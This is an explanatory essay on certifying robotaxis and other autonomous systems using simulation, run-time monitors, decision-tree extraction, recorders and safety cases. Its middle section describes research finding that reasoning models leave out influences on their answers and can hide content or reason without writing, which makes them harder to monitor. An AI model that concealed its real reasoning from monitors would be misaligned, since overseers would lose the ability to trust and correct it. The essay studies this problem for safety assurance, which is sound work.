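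Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers have to choose between interpretability and accuracy less often than people think, because they can often build models that are interpretable from the start and just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results mattered more, because they led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions. Rudin also describes a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes, yet predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs over 130 factors.

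Those examples start from tables of meaningful quantities, which a camera image does not provide. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though some forms of it can be built into a model without losing accuracy. Rudin's case is therefore stronger for the part of the taxi's software that decides how hard to brake once it knows the distance and speed than for the part that has to recognise a child. An end-to-end network does both jobs at once, so a maker who uses such a network gives up interpretability even for the braking decision, where keeping it would have required little sacrifice.

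A choice like Templeton's now exists in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only driving policy with 68 million weights scored higher than two versions of Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA that write out a reason for each driving decision. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion weights. A buyer who preferred Alpamayo because it gives reasons would want to know whether those reasons are true.

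### Tests of whether explanations are faithful

Early tests concerned image classifiers. An attribution method is meant to map the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues destroyed everything a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps did not show what the network had learned.

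Rudin argues more generally that any separate, simpler explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, people cannot tell when it is wrong, and Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. The conclusion about the model goes too far, because a bad explanation removes one reason for trusting a well-tested taxi but does not make the taxi more dangerous.

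Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another kind of explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so a reader would usually have missed what changed the answer. Both models are now old, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest of the reasoning false.

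### Driving models that write out their reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short reason linking what it has seen to a driving decision, and then plans a path. This takes 99 milliseconds, well within the taxi's half-second, so speed no longer prevents a real-time explanation. NVIDIA lists human-readable reasons among the model's advantages. It also reports up to 12 per cent more accurate planning in difficult cases than a version that only plans paths, and 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation.

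Writing a reason may well improve the driving even if the reason doesn't explain it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's planner uses the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reason. The images can therefore determine the path regardless of the written reason.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues measured how much the reasons written by four driving models affect the paths they plan. They altered the reasons, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, and recorded how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

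For Alpamayo-1.5, the most effective change to the reason moved the path 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did, so the reason had some influence, though much less than the images. *CausalDriveBench* had found no influence on the same model, but that probe covered a single scene. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted mainly to whether any ordinary text was present. Deleting the reason or replacing it with dots had on average nearly five times the effect of changing its meaning.

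The researchers also checked whether the models' paths matched their written reasons. When Alpamayo-1.5's reason mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. But the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart. AutoVLA's paths matched its reasons in 187 of 202 scenes.

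AutoVLA's reasons match its path, but they probably did not cause its turns, because the path hardly changed when Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of the reasons. More likely, the reasons and the path both followed from the same images and driving instructions. A certifier who checked only whether the reasons match the path would pass AutoVLA but learn little about how it makes decisions.

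When the researchers erased an object that a model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, the new reason no longer mentioned it. So the reasons do depend on what is in the scene, although the new path did not always follow the new reason.

*CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Across the models, answering well had almost no correlation with planning accurate paths. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, nearly 34 points below the general-purpose model NVIDIA built it from, although its paths were among the more accurate.

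NVIDIA opened a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, it also outputs a chain of reasons meant to help developers check its decisions. The experiments on earlier versions do not prove that the new model's reasons are unfaithful, but a certifier who wanted to rely on those reasons would have to repeat the experiments on the new model.

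### Reasoning that leaves no text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that written reasoning gives people a rare but imperfect opportunity to notice when a model intends to misbehave, and warned that this opportunity might not last. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties this opportunity depends on were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

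One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

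The mathematics result measures what a model can do without writing, and does not show that it hides anything. But it weakens an argument a certifier might have used, that a model's written steps must include the ones that mattered because it could not do the task without writing them down. A model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing could check a bank customer against a sanctions list by one method and write down another.

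OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models reason better without writing out their steps, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer at the same time. That would present Templeton's choice again, but nobody has incident rates for these models as clear as one in 100,000 miles.

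### What a false explanation does to a certificate

A false explanation does the most damage when an authority accepts it in place of other evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, raising an assessor's confidence in the engineering goal from 50 to 90 per cent reduced the driving required without a death from about 275 million miles to 69 million. Suppose the taxi's sensible written reasons raised the assessor's confidence by that much. If the network would have produced equally sensible reasons whether or not it met the goal, they were no evidence that it did, and the certificate was granted after about 206 million too few miles of driving.

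False explanations also mislead engineers, supervisors and courts. If engineers read that the taxi missed a child because of low sun, when it actually failed to distinguish a grey coat from a grey van, they will collect more pictures of low sun and leave the fault uncorrected. A supervisor who reads a false but reassuring reason may not step in. A court may blame a pedestrian for stepping out too suddenly when the network never detected anyone.

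Checking a random sample of explanations reveals little about whether the taxi's explanations of its failures are faithful. Suppose experiments show that 99 per cent of its reasons are faithful. The taxi fails in at most one encounter in a million, so all its failures could be among the 1 per cent of decisions with false reasons. Engineers and courts most need to understand the failures, but a random sample would contain almost none of them.

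If the authority had granted the certificate on measured failure rates alone, the certificate would remain valid even if every reason on the taxi's screen turned out to be false. But if the authority had accepted fewer tests because of those reasons, it could not safely leave the certificate in place after learning they were false.

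## Joining simulation evidence with partial explanation

An authority can't rely on reasons that may be false, but it may be able to use partial explanations that someone can check. These cover only some of an agent's behaviour, such as its failures or one condition it must meet before acting. Several groups have proposed combining them with simulation.

Suppose the authority will accept one failure per million encounters, and the robotaxi's opaque policy fails in 10 of every million simulated encounters. The maker can't explain the policy, so it looks for other ways to reduce the risk and support its figures.

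### Describing how the agent fails

A search for failures usually returns long lists of numbers, one for every movement and sensor error at each time step. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search instead for a short rule that leads to a crash whenever the traffic obeys it. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation that applies words such as "always" and "eventually" to values that change over time. Their program starts with 1,000 random rules and simulates runs that obey each one. A rule scores well if its runs end in crashes that are likely to occur. The program mutates and recombines the best rules over 30 generations.

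In one test, a car turned left across the path of an oncoming car. In one version, the program found the rule that the turning car crashes if the oncoming driver accelerates hard at the start. Of the runs that fit this rule, 96.8 per cent ended in a collision, compared with 0.8 per cent when the program drew every manoeuvre equally often. In another version, the oncoming car switched on its turn signal and then drove straight on, which caused a crash 99.4 per cent of the time. An engineer can see at once from this result that the turning car relies too heavily on turn signals.

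Such a rule also gives a lower bound on the failure probability. In Corso and Kochenderfer's traffic model, the oncoming car has a one in 1,000 chance of switching its signal at each time step. The signal pattern alone therefore causes about one crash per 1,000 encounters of that kind. Like other searches for failures, the method gives no upper bound on that probability. The rules support the first premise, that enough runs or a good enough search can bound the failure rate, mainly by showing where to concentrate importance sampling.

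A readable rule may still explain little. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, one rule fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at two exact values close to zero, and every run that matched it ended in a collision. The rule describes a pedestrian walking at a nearly steady speed but does not explain why the car failed to stop. A hand-written driver model controlled the car, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on a neural network.

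*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, treats interpretable safety validation as a separate category. Newer methods often use language models to describe failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorts recorded failures into readable types without human labelling. The danger is that a language model can write a plausible description of almost any group of failures.

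Two papers from late 2026 test for this. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) has a model describe patterns in a robot's behaviour, such as an arm that stalls on its way to a coffee pot. It then measures how well each description picks out the right video clips from a set held back for the test. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and shuffled descriptions scored 0.58. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which studies software agents, accepts a description only if it fits every failure in its group and none of the most similar failures outside the group. Otherwise, it leaves the group unresolved.

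That unresolved remainder is useful to a certifier. Suppose the robotaxi's maker sorts a representative sample of its simulated failures and finds that, of the 10 per million, five happen in heavy rain, four happen in low sun and one fits no pattern. The authority then knows how much of the measured failure rate is unexplained. It can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, require a better sensor, or ask for a backup system to be tested against each pattern. It could make similar use of the recurring sensor errors that Warner and colleagues found for the truck planner.

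### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action. The robotaxi's tree might have tests for whether an obstacle is nearer than 20 metres and whether the road is wet, and brake if both are true. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to imitate a neural network.

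The network first acts in the simulator while the program records what it does in each situation and then fits a tree to these examples. Next, the tree acts in the simulator. Its mistakes lead it into situations that the network never reached, and the program records what the network would have done there. The program adds these examples to the rest, fits a new tree and repeats the process, for instance 80 times. It gives more weight to situations in which the worst action would do a lot of harm, so the tree uses its comparisons where errors matter. At the end, the program keeps the best tree.

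| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree for Atari Pong has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to take in as a whole, but it is at most 16 levels deep, so a person can trace any single decision through 16 comparisons or fewer. Programs can also check trees much faster than networks. For each of five situations, a program took under three seconds to compute how far the inputs could change before the Pong tree chose a different action. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

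For simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses. The checker found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They fixed the tree by adding one node, then proved in under five seconds that it never loses.

The original network did not have this fault, although it had the same perfect score as the tree. Matching scores therefore do not show that a tree and a network act alike, and engineers may learn nothing about the network from a fault in the tree. The reverse case is worse, because engineers may prove a tree safe while the network has a fault that the tree lacks.

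Bastani and colleagues report scores rather than how often the tree and the network agree, because a high rate of agreement can hide the one disagreement that matters. They construct an example in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single situation and earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

For the robotaxi, a proof about the tree would cover only encounters in which the network makes the same decisions as the tree throughout. If the two agree on 99.9 per cent of decisions and an encounter takes 20 decisions, up to 2 per cent of encounters could contain a disagreement. The proof would then show only that the network's failure rate is at most 2 per cent, which is 20,000 times the authority's limit.

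The maker can avoid the problem by letting the tree make the decisions and using the network only to train it, as Bastani and colleagues intend. The tree is then an exact explanation of the policy. Using the tree lowered the running robot's score by about 4 per cent and did not lower scores in the other tasks. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once.

However, these trees work with numbers that each describe something recognizable. The tree for Atari Pong received the ball's position and speed and the paddle's movements, which another program had extracted from the screen. A tree could decide how hard the taxi should brake after another system has detected the child, but it could not readily detect the child in a camera image.

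### Checking the decision layer separately

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law. The principles layer handles situations where no rule fits or where breaking one is better. For example, a failing drone should enter forbidden airspace over empty land if it would otherwise crash in a town.

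An engineer can then check each layer by a suitable method. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) presents an earlier version of this idea, with formal verification for high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for continuous control, and real-world tests for hardware. Formal verification is feasible for the decisions because the decision-making part of the system rarely uses exact sensor values. It receives alerts such as "obstacle ahead", which are either on or off, so it faces far fewer situations than the camera does.

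Model checking can explore every path the program can take. If the program can ever break a rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that leads there. Fisher, Dennis and Webster let the surroundings send the program any alerts at all, so the result doesn't depend on how common each situation is. For this one layer, the proof replaces the large number of runs and the realistic mix of scenarios that the first two premises require.

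Suppose the robotaxi has a hand-written rule to brake if it believes a person is in its lane within stopping distance. A model checker could prove that the taxi always decides to brake when it holds that belief. If the perception network mistakes the child for a plastic bag, the taxi never forms the belief and drives on without violating the rule. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit. They want to show that an agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, and compare this to how people judge somebody who did their best with the information they had. Such a proof would help a court decide what went wrong but would not prevent the taxi from hitting the child.

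The maker still has to use simulation to measure how often the taxi's beliefs are wrong. This is a narrower task than measuring how often the taxi crashes, and the maker can do it with images and short recordings as well as complete drives.

Fisher and colleagues mentioned a project that verified an unmanned aircraft's decisions against some of the official Rules of the Air. They called this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that no industrial-strength system yet operated at the rules layer. Laws and standards are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into logic before a program can check them. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. An end-to-end driving network has no separate decision layer, so its maker would have to redesign the system to benefit from this approach.

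### Making the agent show that an action is safe

A run-time monitor is a simple component that checks each proposed action and can replace it with a safe one. The Boeing 777 partly works this way. A complex controller flies the plane, while a second controller, based on the older 747, keeps it within limits engineers already understood. In the general form, called Simplex, engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller when it reaches the edge of the set.

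This arrangement assumes that control is the difficult part, but in a car it is perception. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that an ordinary monitor can't solve that problem. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions. Automatic emergency braking is simple, but it may brake too late. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system could intervene at the right times, but would be too complex to verify.

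In a 2020 design from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, the complex controller must supply evidence for each action. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings, and the monitor only checks them. The controller can use any method to find the evidence, including a neural network, because checking evidence is much easier than finding it.

The main example is a car using lidar to check whether it can continue straight ahead in falling snow. Each lidar reading shows that a laser pulse travelled in a straight line to the point that reflected it, so nothing solid stood in between. Snowflakes reflect some pulses early. A simple monitor that counts early reflections has to set a threshold. If the threshold is high, the monitor may miss a motorcycle, which can block fewer than a tenth of the pulses, but if it is low, snow will stop the car on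 an empty road.

In certified control, the main controller filters out the lidar readings it classifies as snowflakes and selects enough of the rest to cover the lane ahead. The lidar unit cryptographically signs each reading, so the controller can omit readings but can't forge them. The monitor then checks that the selected readings reach beyond the stopping distance, span the lane's width and height, include every scan row that crosses the lane, and leave no horizontal gap wider than a set limit.

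Suppose the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards its reflections. This leaves a gap in the certificate that readings from beyond the branch cannot fill, because the branch blocked the pulses. The monitor therefore rejects the certificate, without having to recognise either branches or snow.

Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the path was clear. When they made the controller discard reflections from plastic cables, which stood in for branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, while the controller had 2,231 even without any machine learning. A certificate was about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checked it in tens of milliseconds.

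They also built a monitor for lane markings, which checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several lane detection errors, but it also rejected correct lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they considered too slow for a real car but possible to improve. They demonstrated the monitors on a few cases and did not measure how often the monitors fail.

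The lidar certificate explains only one thing about an action, that the lane was clear of obstacles above a certain size. With the setting Chow and colleagues describe, that size is 90 centimetres at 96 metres, which rules out a car but not a motorcycle. The size decreases at shorter distances and would be about 19 centimetres at 20 metres, but a small child seen from the side might be narrower. A stricter setting would need more readings and a longer check. Thin horizontal objects, such as the arm of a parking barrier, can lie between two scan rows and go undetected.

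The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, so it would stop the robotaxi for a bag as well as for a child. It checks only the lane, so while the child is still between the vans, it lets the taxi continue at full speed. Slowing down before the child enters the lane depends on the policy that nobody can explain.

Within those limits, the monitor reduces the authority's dependence on all four premises, because it checks real sensor readings at every decision, even in situations nobody simulated. It still relies on the sensors, the brakes and an estimate of the stopping distance. Chow and colleagues also assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design, and they contrast this with end-to-end learning. A maker might give an end-to-end network a separate program to pick out the lidar readings, but the certificate would then give even less information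 about why the network chose its path.

A monitor can also check whether an agent is still within the bounds under which an authority certified it. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, suggests that the agent should do this itself while it is working, which would suit approvals that change over time.

### Reconstructing a failure from a recorder

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to use such robots without one. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

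That is plausible for a robot with explicit rules, since the recorder can store which rule applied, but not for a trained network, whose internal states nobody can read.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder that leaves much for the designer to settle. The recorder stores time-stamped records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. This conflicts with one of the suggested uses, in which the robot answers "Why did you just do that?" by consulting its own record. In the operational records, the draft requires only the robot's clock time and some housekeeping data. Sensor readings, motor commands and the "decision code and reason" are optional.

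Investigators also need to know what the people involved saw and intended. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it using witness interviews and the recorder's data.

A recording of an opaque policy is most useful when it is replayed in a simulator with the same software and one thing is changed at a time. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes this precise for a car with a black-box neural controller. Roughly, a necessary explanation is a set of elements of the failed run whose removal would have prevented the failure. The paper evaluates the approach in two driving simulators, one simple and one detailed.

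Suppose the robotaxi hits a child in a grey coat, and engineers replay the crash in simulation. The taxi still hits the child when they remove the low sun, but brakes in time when they repaint the grey van behind the child. They now have evidence that the match between coat and van mattered, and can add it to their list of failure patterns. The replay does not show how the network confuses the two, or whether it would also confuse a green coat with a hedge.

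The unchanged replay should reproduce the crash before anyone draws conclusions from altered versions. If the simulated taxi brakes in time, the simulator may lack something that mattered on the road. A recorder can therefore help expose errors in the simulator, the subject of the third premise, and reveal situations that the campaign left out or that have appeared since. This evidence becomes available only after the authority has let the taxi drive, and sometimes only after somebody has been hurt.

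### Assembling the evidence into a safety case

In July 2025, researchers at the University of York published a procedure for building a safety case around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, call it AMLAS-RL, after an earlier procedure for other kinds of machine learning. It has six stages, each of which produces a written argument and the evidence for it:

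1. Define the safety requirements and the conditions of use.
2. Translate these into requirements for the trained component.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Train the policy and test it.
5. Have an independent team verify it.
6. Install it in the complete system and test that.

If the policy fails at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. They don't see the verification plan, so they can't train the policy to pass it.

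The third stage covers much of what the argument for certifying by simulation assumes. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the inputs the real sensors would. In their example, Imrie and colleagues assume the simulator does this perfectly, and leave a physical robot to future work.

In the example, a small delivery vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. It must succeed in at least 60 per cent of missions before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The verifiers ran 500 random missions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also used data from 5,000 runs to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, and checked the model too.

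| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements on average but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the third stage, so the vehicle never reached deployment. The independent verification revealed the two failures, whereas the vehicle would have passed on the random missions alone.

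The vehicle succeeded in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 missions, but the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on its success rate is about 57.7 per cent, so the developers had not shown that it meets the 60 per cent requirement. The 250 harder missions do not clearly show that it falls short either, because a vehicle that succeeds exactly 60 per cent of the time would do that badly nearly one time in four. The team also compared the limit of 20 time steps with an average, but the limit applies to each mission, and many missions could exceed it even when the average is 16.

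The printed formulas for the formal check also contain an error. They swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so, read literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60 per cent of the time. The results suggest that the team checked the intended property, but a person still has to review the formula because a proof establishes only what its formula states.

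AMLAS-RL sets out why the developers believe the policy is safe enough, without explaining the policy itself, and gives an authority specific claims to challenge. Partial explanations can serve as evidence within it. For the sixth stage, Imrie and colleagues mention a log of erroneous behaviour and a safety layer that overrides dangerous actions, which closely resemble the recorder and the monitor.

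### The robotaxi with a monitor and a map of its failures

Suppose the maker adds a lidar monitor that brakes whenever the lane isn't clear for the full stopping distance. The policy alone fails 10 times per million encounters, and in tests the monitor misses one obstacle in 1,000. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the monitor misses obstacles at the same rate when the policy fails. The combined system would then fail once per 100 million encounters, a hundredth of the authority's limit.

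That would be right only if the monitor were no more likely to miss an obstacle when the policy fails than at any other time. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the policy fails in encounter *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the monitor misses the obstacle. Even if the two fail independently within each encounter, the chance that both fail is

average of *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*) = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

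The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both the policy and the monitor, as they were for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. Heavy rain is a likely cause, since it blurs the camera image and scatters the lidar's pulses. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain. The policy fails in one in 200 of those encounters, which accounts for five of its 10 failures per million. The monitor misses half the obstacles in heavy rain and one in 2,000 in all other encounters.

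The average rates are still 10 per million and one in 1,000. But in heavy rain the monitor prevents only half of the policy's five failures, so about 2.5 per million remain. That is above the authority's limit and 250 times the figure obtained by multiplying the two average rates. If the maker knows only those averages, it can't rule out that the monitor misses every obstacle the policy misses, which would leave the combined rate at 10 per million.

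The maker tests the monitor against each pattern in the map of known failures and finds that it works well in low sun but badly in heavy rain. The maker then excludes heavy rain from the operational design domain, so the taxi stops safely when heavy rain begins. About five policy failures per million remain, and the monitor should prevent nearly all of them.

"Nearly all" also needs evidence. The maker can collect 300 of the remaining policy failures, sampled in proportion to how often each kind really occurs, and run the monitor on them. This takes about 60 million simulated encounters, or 33 hours on the 1,000 fast simulators. If the monitor stops the taxi in time in all 300, its miss rate for such failures is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the combined rate is below about 0.05 per million. Failures from a search designed to cause crashes would need to be weighted correctly,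 because the search may find too many of the kind that the monitor handles well. The simulator must also reproduce whatever disturbs both sensors. If its rain affects only the camera, the monitor will look far more independent than it is.

| Risk | Simulated failure rate | Braking monitor | Map of failure patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey coat against a grey van | Counted only if the simulator contains it | Mostly covered, because lidar measures distance | Listed once somebody finds it |
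| Heavy rain | Counted if the simulated rain is realistic | May fail together with the policy | Can justify excluding heavy rain |
| Child who steps out too close to the taxi | Counted | Acts too late | Can show where the taxi should slow down |
| Turning into the path of a cyclist | Counted | Not covered, because it checks only the lane ahead | Listed once somebody finds it |
| New version of the policy | Needs new runs | Still works, but may face different failures | May be out of date |
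| Road more slippery than assumed | Missed | Missed if it uses the same assumption | Missed |

A monitor also adds its own risk. If it brakes unnecessarily once in 10,000 encounters, and one in ten of those stops leads to a rear-end crash, it causes 10 crashes per million encounters, as many as the policy's original failures. Most would probably be less serious than hitting a child, but the maker still has to count them, and a simulation campaign that counts only collisions with pedestrians will miss them.

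A slippery road could make all three items fail at once. If the maker has overestimated the grip of wet asphalt, as in the earlier braking example, the monitor accepts a clear distance of 14 metres when the taxi needs 19. The map contains no pattern for this failure because it never occurred in simulation. Here the policy and the monitor share a mistaken assumption rather than a sensor. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, but a day of braking tests on wet streets probably would.

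## What aviation and road authorities have accepted as evidence

Authorities have approved some automated decision-making based partly on simulation. The best precedent is ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of collisions. Its developers used very large simulations to design its advice and to argue that the advice was safe.

### A table that tells pilots to climb or descend

Airliners have carried collision-avoidance equipment for decades. The older system, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and the rules became harder to change as exceptions accumulated. From about 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a replacement. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory specified how aircraft move and which outcomes to avoid, and a computer worked out the best advice for every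 situation in advance.

In the basic design, a situation comes down to five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advice already given. Let *s* be one combination of these values and *a* a possible piece of advice. The expected cost of giving that advice is

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + the sum over *s′* of *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × the lowest *J*(*s′*, *a′*).

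Here *c* is the immediate cost, which is high for a near-collision and low for disturbing the pilot, and *P* is the probability that situation *s* turns into *s′* a second later. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other, a method called dynamic programming, and produces a table with millions of entries. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost, averaging over several entries because its measurements are uncertain.

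Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and one point for an alert. If these were the only penalties, the system would alert the pilot only when an alert lowered the chance of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000. If pilots receive too many needless alerts, engineers can raise the penalty for an alert and recompute the table.

Aviation authorities accept urgent advice that comes with no real-time explanation. The pilot hears "Climb, climb" without a reason and should respond within about five seconds, which leaves no time for one. But an engineer can explain the advice faithfully afterwards by looking up the entry, comparing the expected costs of climbing and descending, and tracing both to the stated costs and the model of flight.

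### What simulation, proof and flight tests each added

The developers needed realistic encounters between aircraft to test the table. Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings from across the United States to build encounter models, which give the probabilities of how altitude, speed, climb rate and turning vary together and change from second to second. Sampling from these models produces new encounters that resemble the recorded ones without repeating them.

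The developers counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, the definition that Corso and colleagues give. They simulated each encounter with and without the system and calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (probability of a near-collision with the system) / (probability without it).

The ratio is less sensitive than a plain failure rate to errors in the encounter model. If the model produces every kind of dangerous encounter twice as often as it really occurs, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio is still wrong if the model has the wrong mix of encounters. The developers also had to count near-collisions that happened only because a pilot followed the advice.

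Researchers then searched for failures using adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable sequence of events leading to a failure. They found near-collisions with prototypes of ACAS X in encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also ran the old and new systems side by side to look for encounters that only the new one handled badly, because a lower average risk could have hidden such cases.

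In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically which positions and speeds make a given piece of advice safe, under simplifying assumptions about how both aircraft fly. They compared the result with a version of the table and found that some of its advice conflicted with the proof. This gave the developers specific entries to examine, which random sampling might have taken a very long time to find.

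Flight tests began in 2013. They checked assumptions built into the simulations, such as the quality of real tracking data and the timing of the alerts. A few dozen or even a few hundred staged encounters were too few to measure a very small collision probability.

In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published standards for the airliner version of ACAS X, including its tables. A manufacturer has to show that its software gives the advice the standard specifies, which it can do with ordinary traced requirements and tests. Simulation therefore helped to justify the requirement, while conventional software certification covered the code. A robotaxi's trained network has no such table to match. The small ACAS Xu neural networks that researchers often use to test proof methods imitate tables for a drone version, and airliners do not carry them.

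### Why driving is harder

Even a small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 quantities, compared with five in the basic collision table, so nobody could fill in a table for every such image. The physics is also simpler in the air. An airliner's motion over the next 40 seconds depends on its speed, its climb rate and limits that engineers know well, while a simulated street also has to reproduce what a camera would record.

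| Premise | ACAS X | Robotaxi with an end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Enough runs or a good search | Engineers can also check the table's entries directly | No comparable list of cases to check |
| The right situations | Radar recordings show how aircraft meet | Streets contain objects that nobody has listed |
| A truthful simulator | Mostly has to model motion and tracking errors | Also has to model images, road grip and people's reactions |
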